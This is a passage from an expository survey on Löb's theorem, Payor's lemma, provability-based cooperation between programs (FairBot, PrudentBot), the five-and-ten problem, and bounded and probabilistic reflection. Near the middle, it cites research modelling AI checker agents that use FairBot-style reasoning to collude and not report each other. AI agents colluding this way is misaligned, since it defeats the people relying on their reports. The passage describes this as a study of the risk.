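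FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements. Consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA with □⊥ added as an axiom, and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves that 0 = 1. The enlarged system proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

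Like the agents that rely on a rule of action, FairBot acts safely without a proof that it does. It can't prove its own safety because its opponent might be DefectBot, a program that always defects. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove that "DefectBot cooperates" has no proof. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove any sentence unprovable.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets $2 when it could have had $3 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare it to infecting one's friends with a cold as a favour to the virus for not having mutated into something worse.

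Their improved program, PrudentBot, adds a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, because PA + Con(PA) proves that "DefectBot cooperates" has no proof in PA. An argument like the one above then shows that PrudentBot cooperates with both.

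### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof uses introspection and an auxiliary sentence ψ that the diagonal lemma supplies. James Payor found a similar result that needs neither. *Payor's lemma* states that, for every sentence x,

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The hypothesis is that x comes about if there is a proof that a proof of x would bring x about. The derivation takes six lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
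|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the hypothesis of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | x | logic, from 3 and 5 |

The proof uses only necessitation and distribution, so the lemma holds in K, the modal logic with only these two properties, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes. The proof also needs no auxiliary fixed point, because the hypothesis already connects x with a statement about the provability of x.

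One can check the lemma with a diagram of worlds joined by arrows. Suppose its hypothesis holds at every world, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so an arrow leads from u to a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that an arrow leads from v to a world where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world an arrow from v leads to, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any arrangement of arrows, including the endless chains that GL forbids.

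Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so any agent to which Payor's lemma applies also satisfies that hypothesis. Without Löb's axiom, the converse can fail. In the earlier diagram of one world that sees itself, with x false, □x → x is true but □(□x → x) → x is false. Payor's lemma therefore assumes more about the agent than Löb's theorem does, but it works in a weaker logic. For ordinary provability the two hypotheses are equivalent, because Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x.

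### A group that checks whether it can rely on itself

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to three agents. Let A, B and C mean that the first, second and third agents cooperate, respectively, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent has a proof system that includes PA, and [a]φ, [b]φ and [c]φ mean that the first, second and third agents' systems prove φ, respectively. In this argument, □φ means that all three systems prove φ.

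The first agent's rule is to cooperate if its system proves □E → E, which says that if everyone can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. The others follow the same rule:

- ⊢ [a](□E → E) → A
- ⊢ [b](□E → E) → B
- ⊢ [c](□E → E) → C

If all three systems prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate. Therefore ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. This is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma with E for x, and the combined □ obeys necessitation and distribution because each system's □ does. So ⊢ E, and everyone cooperates.

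In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. A group can lack this property, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand their own group. The agents in the theorem cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. By the lemma, a group of such agents is trustworthy and cooperates.

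A reader of Critch's first post noticed that if an agent could prove that no proof of E exists, □E → E would be true only because its antecedent is false, and the rule would still make the agent cooperate. But agents that share one consistent system can never find such a proof, for the same reason that FairBot can't prove that it defects against DefectBot.

Payor describes a version for two programs in the comments. The first program cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead the other to cooperate, so A ↔ □(□A → B). This looks like a more careful FairBot, but it does the same thing:

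- If □B holds, then □(□A → B) holds, because a conditional follows from its consequent. So A holds.
- If A holds, then so does □(□A → B). Introspection shows that this fact is itself provable, which gives □A and then □□A. Distribution combines □□A with □(□A → B) to give □B.

So A is equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* also notes this equivalence. For programs that use ordinary provability, Payor's lemma therefore gives a simpler proof rather than different behaviour. Critch estimates that the proof takes about six lines, versus about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

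### Choosing an action by what one can prove about it

FairBot and Critch's agents follow fixed strategies for a known game, in which "cooperate" already has a meaning. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) asks how to turn Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma into general procedures for making decisions. Demski calls □x *belief*, □x → x *reliability* and □(□x → x) *trust*, since the last is a belief in one's own reliability about x. In these terms, Löb's theorem states that trust implies belief. Payor's lemma states that if an agent can prove that trust makes x true, then it believes x.

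To use Löb's theorem, an agent arranges for its belief in some desirable x to make x true. In general, the agent searches for proofs of what would follow from each action, then takes the action with the best result it has found. To use Payor's lemma, the agent instead arranges for *trust* about x to make x true. A commenter compares this to an assurance contract, in which people pledge to give money only if enough others do, because signing such a pledge is easier than donating unconditionally.

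Demski sketches a decision procedure based on Payor's lemma but is not sure it is the right one. For ordinary provability, it is closely related to the first procedure because trust and belief are equivalent in that case. It might matter more for agents that reason with probabilities, where Demski expects Payor's lemma to generalize better.

Demski also worries that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. An agent nearly certain that both PA and PA + Con(PA) are sound has little reason to care which it uses, but the choice can decide whether two agents cooperate. For example, if PrudentBot used PA for both of its tests, it would no longer cooperate with its own copy, because PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

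The first procedure is fragile, but its more basic problem is that any statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then X" is automatically true when the agent doesn't take the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that a reasonable-looking agent can end up with the $5. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays out the bill it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

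"if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since the $5 is not in fact better.

Let F be "the agent takes the $5", T be "the agent takes the $10", and u be the amount it gets. Let P be the sentence (F → u = 5) ∧ (T → u = 0). To keep the logic simple, assume the agent finds any proof that exists.

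| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → F | the agent's code, since 5 is greater than 0 |
| 2 | F → u = 5 | the world's code |
| 3 | F → ¬T | the agent takes only one bill |
| 4 | F → (T → u = 0) | logic, from 3 |
| 5 | F → P | logic, from 2 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | logic, from 1 and 5 |
| 7 | P | Löb's rule, from 6 |
| 8 | □P | necessitation, from 7 |
| 9 | F | logic, from 1 and 8 |

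So the agent proves that it would get nothing by taking the $10, and takes the $5. Line 4, the odd step, holds only because an agent that takes the $5 doesn't take the $10. PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" for the same reason, but the agent's code gives it no reason to act on that proof.

Every statement in the derivation is true. The agent does take the $5, so both halves of P are true. More thinking would not help, because further proofs can't overturn a correct one. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P *spurious*, since it makes the $10 look bad only because the agent won't take it.

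*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to line 1. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two bills and acts on it. Even if a proof of P exists, the agent might not take the $5, because it might first find a proof that favours the $10. To establish line 1, the agent would have to rule this out, but it can't in general prove that its system contains no contrary proof. The post adds that an agent that looks only for P is too strange to be interesting.

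The objection is correct about an agent that stops at the first ranking, but not about the agent above, which takes the $5 if *any* proof favours it. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss agents that act on the first proof they find. If such an agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple world, because the genuine comparison has a very short proof. But one can replace the world's code with provably equivalent code that is much harder to analyse. The genuine proof then becomes long, while the spurious one can stay short because it bypasses the complicated code. So the problem depends on the details of the agent, but trying short proofs first doesn't reliably remove it.

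### Keeping the agent from predicting itself

The spurious proof works by establishing which bill the agent will take, so a natural remedy is to prevent the agent from proving this in advance. One way is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5. Suppose PA still proved P. PA also proves from the world's code that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10, whereas P implies that it gets nothing. PA would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and so takes the $5. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take the $10, and PA could prove that too, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove P. The derivation breaks at line 1, because a proof of P no longer leads the agent to take the $5.

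An agent that learns from experience can follow a similar rule by sometimes doing something else when it becomes too sure of what it will do. It then gradually learns what each action leads to. Ordinary uncertainty about its actions is not enough. For example, an agent may know that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it turn right instead of left. If it expects to turn right only when damaged, it will associate turning right with the other bad effects of the damage, so it will always turn left.

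The drawback of deliberate unpredictability is that the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or dismisses it as a one-off. The agent's experiments would then suggest that stealing is profitable, although an agent that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job. The remedy works for the two bills because the agent's reward depends only on which bill it takes, but it can mislead the agent when others respond to how it makes its decisions.

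### What separates the two cases

FairBot and the agent that takes the $5 use the same rule of inference, and each proves a true sentence. In both cases the code guarantees reflection for that sentence, so unlike the man with the stars, neither agent relies on mere self-confidence. The difference is plausibly that the sentence FairBot makes true by proving it, "We both cooperate," is worth making true, unlike the other agent's "I would get nothing by taking the $10."

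A commenter on Demski's comparison says that having □x → x means being willing to bring x about because one believes it, which makes sense only if x is good. If x is bad, the commenter calls the same disposition "harmful fatalism".

Changing the action that a self-fulfilling belief predicts can make the belief harmful instead of helpful, even when the logic stays the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. It is the mirror image of DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a limited search, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates. In a proof system that treats the two actions alike, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Two DupocBots cooperate if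 their searches are long enough, so two CupodBots with the same search defect, even though they cooperate by default. When a DupocBot meets a CupodBot with the same search, the symmetry implies that they choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This supports the answer, but a designer can't avoid the harm by picking a good sentence. In the five-and-ten problem, the designer wants the agent to take the better bill and never chooses P. The agent's rule for comparing actions makes P self-fulfilling as a side effect. The agent also can't screen out bad sentences by proving which actions have good results, because such proofs misled it in the first place.

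It also matters whether acting on a conditional makes its antecedent true. Consider a program that cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent does too". A proof makes the program cooperate, so if PA is sound, the opponent cooperates too. A sound PA could not prove the conditional by proving that the program defects, because the program would then cooperate. The agent with the two bills acts on "if I take the $10, I get nothing" by not taking the $10. This makes the antecedent false, so the agent never finds out what the $10 would have brought. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about learning agents, which may never correct a mistaken belief about an action if the belief stops them from trying it.

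So the rules of inference are not to blame, and a designer has to look for two kinds of harm. CupodBot makes a bad outcome true without any conditional about an action it avoids. The agent with the two bills goes wrong because of such a conditional.

Whether an outcome is good also depends on who is judging. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Two such agents could use FairBot's argument to agree not to report each other. The people relying on their reports would want to prevent the belief "we both cooperate" from making itself true.

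## Whether Löb's theorem holds when proofs are limited in length

The FairBot of the last section searches through all of PA's proofs, which no real program can do. A program that must stop can act only on proofs within some length limit. Let □ₖφ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to □ₖ, because for any single limit k, PA can prove □ₖφ → φ even when it doesn't prove φ. But Löb's conclusion does follow when one argument covers all limits together, and cooperation between programs with limited searches depends on this result.

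### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

For every number k and every sentence φ,

⊢ □ₖφ → φ.

This is called bounded reflection. The argument by cases that PA couldn't complete for ordinary provability works here because only finitely many strings have at most k symbols. If none of them is a proof of φ, PA can prove ¬□ₖφ by listing the strings and verifying that each one is not a proof of φ.

The engineer who signs an order before her computer has finished can use this. Suppose the gates open only if the computer finds a PA proof of at most a million symbols that the bridge will hold. She can prove today that any such proof would be right, without learning whether the bridge will hold. Löb's theorem rules this out when proofs can be any length.

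She has to fix the limit in advance, though. Since every proof has some length, the statement "for every k, □ₖφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, which PA proves only if it proves φ.

### What this trust costs

Checking every string is infeasible, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. A cleverer proof avoids this search by using a definition of truth. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can for sentences up to any given length. It can then show that every line of a proof with at most k symbols is true, including the last line, φ.

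When φ is a contradiction, bounded reflection says that φ has no proof of at most k symbols. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long PA's proofs of these finite consistency statements must be. Friedman showed that the length grows at least as fast as some positive power of k, and Pudlák later showed that it is at most polynomial in k.

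The lower bound comes from a version of Gödel's sentence that limits proof length. Let D be the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", so that D ↔ ¬□ₖD. As with G, if PA is consistent, it has no proof of D that short, so D is true. PA can prove D by checking that no string of at most k symbols is a proof of D, but every PA proof of D has more than k symbols.

Suppose that checking a proof of k symbols takes at most kᶜ symbols, for some fixed c. A short proof of D would then lead to a contradiction of roughly kᶜ symbols. So if PA proves that no contradiction of about that length exists, a short additional argument proves D. The consistency proof must therefore have nearly k symbols itself.

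D also limits self-trust. Reflection for D, □ₖD → D, is equivalent to D by a short argument, so proving it takes nearly k symbols or more. A reasoner therefore can't prove reflection for every sentence when k is much larger than the length of the proofs he can write.

The proofs are probably much longer if a weaker system has to prove that a stronger one has no short contradiction. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary mathematician, Ulphia, who finds "PA is consistent" meaningless but understands "PA has no contradiction shorter than n" for n of manageable size. She wants a proof of this in a weak system she accepts. Pudlák conjectures that in a sufficiently weaker system the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof shown to Ulphia would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, and she might reasonably keep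 looking for longer ones. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Freund and Pakhomov (2017) give a form of the conjecture in which the weaker theory is T and the stronger one is T plus the statement that T is consistent. A proof of the conjecture seems far off, because it would also show that P ≠ NP and so settle the central open question about which problems computers can solve quickly.

### One proof for all limits

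Bounded reflection treats each limit separately. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch worked out what happens when a single proof covers every limit. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). "Parametric" means that the sentence the theorem is applied to may mention the limit, as in "this program cooperates when it searches up to k symbols."

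The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Binary notation does this.
- It allows abbreviations.
- It can check a proof of ℓ symbols with a proof of at most E(ℓ) symbols, where E(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ.

Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds E(c · lg k) for every constant c. When a limit is a longer expression, it goes in angle brackets, so □⟨f(k)⟩φ means that φ has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. The theorem states that there is a number k̂ such that

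if ⊢ for every k, □⟨f(k)⟩p[k] → p[k],
then ⊢ for every k > k̂, p[k].

This doesn't conflict with bounded reflection, because the premise is much stronger. Take p[k] to be 0 = 1 for every k, and let f(k) be k. PA proves each instance of the premise separately, but the proofs get longer as k grows, at least as fast as Friedman's power of k. A single proof for all k would yield a proof of each instance with only about lg k extra symbols, which are needed to write down k. Any positive power of k eventually outgrows lg k, so if PA is consistent, it has no such proof.

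### What each step of the proof costs

Critch's proof follows Löb's but also keeps track of proof length. It uses a second limit, g(k), which grows faster than every constant multiple of lg k but slowly enough to keep the total in line 5 below f(k). For example, if f(k) is k, then g(k) can be (lg k)². In the table, p, ψ, f and g all depend on k, and c is a constant that may change from line to line.

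| Line | PA proves, for every k | Reason and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□⟨g⟩ψ → p) | diagonal lemma, one proof for all k |
| 2 | □⟨c lg k⟩(ψ → (□⟨g⟩ψ → p)) | necessitation, plus writing down k |
| 3 | □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨g + c lg k⟩(□⟨g⟩ψ → p) | distribution, which adds the lengths |
| 4 | □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨E(g)⟩□⟨g⟩ψ | introspection, at the cost of checking a proof |
| 5 | □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨g + E(g) + c lg k⟩p | distribution, from 3 and 4 |
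| 6 | □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨f⟩p, if k is large | the total in line 5 is below f |
| 7 | □⟨g⟩ψ → p, if k is large | the premise of the theorem |
| 8 | ψ, if k is large | line 1 |
| 9 | □⟨g⟩ψ, if k is larger still | necessitation, since g exceeds c lg k |
| 10 | p, if k is larger still | logic, from 7 and 9 |

Introspection adds the most to the proof's length. Necessitation adds little here because PA proves the general statement once, in a fixed number of symbols, and each instance then needs only the extra symbols to write down the particular k. If each k needed its own proof of ψ, line 9 could fail, because the lengths of those proofs might grow faster than g.

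The threshold k̂ is an ordinary number, because "there is a number k̂" stands outside ⊢ in the theorem. PA's proof of the conclusion contains a numeral for k̂ with finitely many digits. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worries that k̂ might instead be a nonstandard number, larger than every number that one can count to, in which case a program would never reach it.

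### FairBot with a limited search

FairBotₖ is FairBot with a search that covers only PA proofs of at most k symbols. Let C[k] be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with its own copy". If C[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. PA can verify this from the program's code with k left as a variable, so

⊢ for every k, □ₖC[k] → C[k].

Critch's theorem then implies that PA has a single general proof of C[k] for all k above some threshold. Putting a particular k into that proof adds about lg k symbols in each place where k occurs. Raising the limit from a million to a billion adds about ten binary digits per place. So once k is large enough, the proof of C[k] fits within k symbols, and the two programs find it and cooperate.

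The proof contains no record of either program's search. It refers to proofs of at most k symbols only through a formula, which is short even if the proofs it describes are enormous. The self-referential sentence ψ replaces the endless nesting that the first program might seem to need, namely a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. No proof of k symbols has room for that nesting.

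The theorem can also show that a program defects. Consider a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k this program defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell said in 2022 that the program cooperates with CooperateBot, as one would expect if the search failed. But a proof that the program defects also shows that "I cooperate" is false, so a few more symbols turn it into a proof of the conditional, which would make the program defect. "The program defects" is thus self-fulfilling, and the bounded theorem makes it provable. The same kind of conditional misled the agent that took the $5.

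### A gap in the published proof

In July 2026, Levine had the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol audit a list of open problems for his survey. While checking one of them, the model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28.

Levine's account of the episode doesn't describe the gap, but his open problem mentions "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem", which points to line 6 of the table. PA has to use the fact that f eventually exceeds the total in line 5, so this fact must be provable in PA, not just true.

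An example shows that the difference matters. Let p[k] be the sentence "no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1". Let f(k) be k if p[k] holds, and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows fast enough. PA also proves the premise of the theorem. Either p[k] holds, and the conditional follows, or f(k) is 0, and the antecedent is false because no proof has zero symbols. The theorem would then let PA prove p[k] for all large k, which amounts to proving its own consistency. PA can't do that if it is consistent, so the theorem fails for this f. For the same reason, PA can't prove that f keeps growing.

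Levine's "repaired" cooperation argument is presumably the argument for FairBotₖ with this growth condition proved inside the system. The result about FairBotₖ still holds because FairBotₖ's limit is k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of lg k.

### From an assumption about checking to a theorem

Critch assumed that the cost of checking a proof is proportional to its length, and left the proof system unspecified. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues specified one: PA with names for the two actions and an axiom saying that these names stand for 0 and 1 in some order. They count the symbols at every step of a proof and don't need abbreviations. In place of Critch's assumption, they prove that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then □⟨ℓ⟩φ has a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. The system can also prove this about itself, as line 4 requires.

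A polynomial of degree 16 grows much faster than Critch's estimate, but it suffices because the argument only requires checking very short proofs. Their length is at most a fixed power of lg k, so the sixteenth power of their length is also at most a fixed power of lg k, which k eventually exceeds.

The argument may hold only for very large k. With g(k) = (lg k)², and ignoring constants, the bound on checking in line 4 is (lg k)³², which stays below k only once k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A better choice of g would lower this figure, and checking may take far less than the bound allows. Still, the theorem establishes that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for all large k without giving a limit at which anyone could run them. Duclaux and colleagues note that their method shows that thresholds exist but doesn't compute them.

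They checked the whole theory in Lean. An earlier paper from the same project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, had formalized nine programs, with hand-written proofs of how they play against one another, in what Levine calls a bespoke proof calculus. The new version is about actual PA proofs and runs to about 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of these are for the polynomial bound, which gives an idea of how much work was left out when the bound was simply assumed. AI agents built on Claude wrote most of the code over about two months, while the authors designed the definitions and statements. Lean checks the proofs, but a reader still has to trust the underlying logic library and ten definitions, such as how to count a proof's length.

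### Searches that fail

Self-fulfilling statements have short proofs, but it can take a long proof to show that a search found nothing. For example, every short search for a proof of the sentence D fails, and no short proof shows this.

This leaves some games undecided. Suppose FairBotₖ meets a program that defects if it finds a proof, also of at most k symbols, that its opponent is CupodBot. FairBotₖ isn't CupodBot, so the search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ must prove within k symbols that a search of k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it can, their system can prove in about k symbols that it is consistent for proofs of nearly k symbols. Nobody knows whether the system can do that. Friedman's lower bound doesn't rule it out, and Pudlák's upper bound is too large to guarantee it. It is therefore also unknown whether FairBotₖ cooperates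 with this program or defects against it.

A similar problem arises for PrudentBot when proofs can be any length. The solution there is to use PA + Con(PA) to prove that a search in PA fails. When proofs are limited in length, the natural solution is to give a larger limit to the program that has to prove that the search fails.

### How much longer the conclusion's proof can be

Critch's theorem accounts for proof length but does not address the shortest length possible. Suppose a system proves □P → P in k symbols, where □ is ordinary provability, with no limit on proof length. In a survey published in September 2026, Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might then need, given k and the length of P.

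Most of the twelve lines in Löb's proof add little to its length. They require only writing out the fixed point, which is slightly longer than P, and a few standard facts about it. Line 11 adds more because it infers □ψ from the proof of ψ, and the system has to check that whole proof, including the k symbols of the original hypothesis. Pudlák takes it as a basic fact that such checking takes only polynomially many symbols, so the total should be polynomial too. Levine wants a bound of this kind for one standard system, with all its constants stated, so that an engineer could work out how long a search to allow. He also asks for the smallest bound that holds.

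For programs, the corresponding task is to choose a specific system and coding, prove the growth condition inside it, and use the repaired argument to calculate a threshold for k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. Levine suggests starting with an experiment. One could write a proof search for a weak system, give it two agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would indicate whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions.

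## Whether Löb's theorem holds when belief is a matter of probability

A program with a limited search still accepts only what it has proved, but most beliefs have weaker support than a proof, and people hold them to different degrees. To test whether Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, we can read □φ as *p-belief*, "I give φ a probability of at least p". Below, P(φ) is an agent's probability for φ, and p is 0.9. Löb's axiom fails under this reading, because an agent can be confident that it is reliable about a claim it considers almost certainly false.

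### Trust without belief

Suppose an agent gives x a probability of 0.05 and is 95% sure that its probability for x is below 0.9. The conditional □x → x is true whenever □x is false, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 0.95. That is enough for p-belief, so □(□x → x) holds. Löb's axiom implies that the agent then believes x, but it doesn't. As Demski puts it in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, an agent can think its belief about x is probably very accurate without giving x a high probability.

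PA can't trust itself in this way because, if it is consistent, it can't prove that any given sentence is unprovable in PA. An agent whose beliefs are probabilities can often tell that it doesn't believe something, which makes reflection likely to hold.

But an agent can have this kind of trust and still expect to be wrong if it believes x. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that it won't believe x, and that in the remaining 5% of cases it will believe x and be wrong. It still gives □x → x a probability of 0.95, but the probability of x *given* that it believes x is zero. The engineer who sets the gates today to open on tomorrow's result needs this conditional probability to be high, so escaping Löb's theorem is not enough for her.

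### Where Löb's proof breaks

Necessitation causes no trouble if the agent gives every theorem probability 1, but distribution can now lose certainty. If φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.9, they may fail in different tenths of the cases, and the probability of ψ may then be as low as 0.8. In general, the probability of ψ can fall short of 1 by as much as the sum of the two premises' shortfalls. If φ → ψ is a theorem, its shortfall is zero, so ψ is at least as probable as φ.

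The table follows Löb's proof and includes these losses. Angle brackets now hold a probability, so □⟨0.8⟩φ means that φ has a probability of at least 0.8.

| Line | The agent's theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | distribution over a theorem, with no loss |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | introspection |
| 4 | □ψ → □⟨0.8⟩φ | distribution, from 2 and 3 |
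| 5 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis of Löb's theorem |

The proof fails here because line 5 requires a probability of 0.9 for φ and line 4 gives only 0.8. It would work with the stronger hypothesis □⟨0.8⟩φ → φ. It would also work if introspection were exact, that is, if an agent that believed ψ were *certain* that it believed ψ, because line 4 would then lose no probability. The losses in distribution therefore block Löb's proof only if introspection is also imperfect.

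When p is 1, distribution holds with no loss of probability, and introspection must be given up. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) add a symbol for an agent's own probabilities to a theory that includes arithmetic. Their theory has necessitation and the usual laws of probability for finitely many alternatives. They show that it becomes inconsistent with the added axiom "if φ has probability 1, then the statement that φ has probability 1 also has probability 1".

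The proof takes the earlier argument about a reasoner who keeps introspection and never believes both a claim and its negation, and applies it to a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". The introspection axiom might still be true of some agent, as long as the agent's theory doesn't assert it. *How to express self-referential probability* instead restates introspection with a truth predicate, much as Gorbow restated the truth axiom for knowledge.

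By Gödel's second theorem, the theory can't prove that whatever it proves has probability 1, just as Gorbow's theory couldn't prove that whatever it proves is known. Weaver's system could prove the corresponding statement about assertibility because it doesn't rule out that an absurdity is assertible.

### Probabilities that describe themselves almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a language to describe its own probabilities with an error smaller than any ordinary fraction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the safety of advanced AI.)

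Their P assigns weights, adding up to 1, to the structures that satisfy some theory, and P(φ) is the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. They call such a P *coherent*. The language also contains a symbol for P, so one must distinguish the actual probability of φ from what a sentence says about it. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* starts with the most natural requirement, that for all fractions a and b

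a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this requirement. There is a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". The requirement implies that P(G) is below 1 if and only if "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. Since that sentence is equivalent to G, P(G) would be below 1 if and only if it equaled 1.

The four authors therefore kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

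Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the *reflection principle* with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," where "you" is the probability assignment P. If P gave the sentence a probability below 30%, the principle would require P to assign 100% to that fact, and therefore to the sentence itself. If P gave it a probability above 30%, P would have to assign 100% to the sentence being false, and therefore 0% to the sentence. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 30%.

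The principle applies only to *open* intervals, which exclude their endpoints. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and does the same for any narrower open interval around 0.3. But no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, so P needn't assign probability 1 to either side. P assigns 0.3 to "my probability is below 0.3" because that is the sentence itself. In the structures where the sentence is true, the symbol's value is below 0.3 by less than every positive ordinary fraction, so these structures contain nonstandard numbers.

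The same reasoning locates the failure in Löb's proof. Let φ have probability 0.05, and let ψ be equivalent to □ψ → φ.

- If P(ψ) were above 0.9, P would be certain of □ψ. Then ψ would be as probable as φ, which is only 0.05.
- If P(ψ) were below 0.9, P would be certain that □ψ is false. Then ψ would have probability 1.

So P(ψ) is exactly 0.9, and the agent p-believes ψ. But ψ is false just when □ψ is true and φ is false, which has probability 0.1. Since φ has probability 0.05, □ψ has probability at most 0.15. The agent p-believes ψ but thinks it probably doesn't p-believe ψ, so introspection fails at line 3.

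The principle also strengthens the opening counterexample. If x has probability 0.05, P assigns probability 1 to □x being false, and so also to □x → x. A commenter on *Probabilistic Löb theorem* therefore argues that no proof could establish a probabilistic version of the theorem, because any P of this kind would violate it.

### What the existence proof does not supply

The proof that such a P exists starts with the set of all coherent probability functions that give the underlying theory probability 1. It maps each function in the set to all the functions that give probability 1 to the true statements "a < P(φ) < b" about the original function. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, then implies that some function gives probability 1 to the true statements of this form about itself.

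The proof gives no way to compute that function. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain open until someone found a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The principle also doesn't settle which of many possible functions an agent should use, and some of them recreate the five-and-ten problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considers a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. One action pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth $9 on average. The other pays $5. Some P can assign probability 1 to the agent taking the $5 and probability 0 to the better action. The symbol for P may represent this 0 as a positive number smaller than every positive fraction. The principle hardly limits the probability of G *given* such an improbable action, so that probability may be more than half. The better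 action then seems worth less than $5, and the agent doesn't take it.

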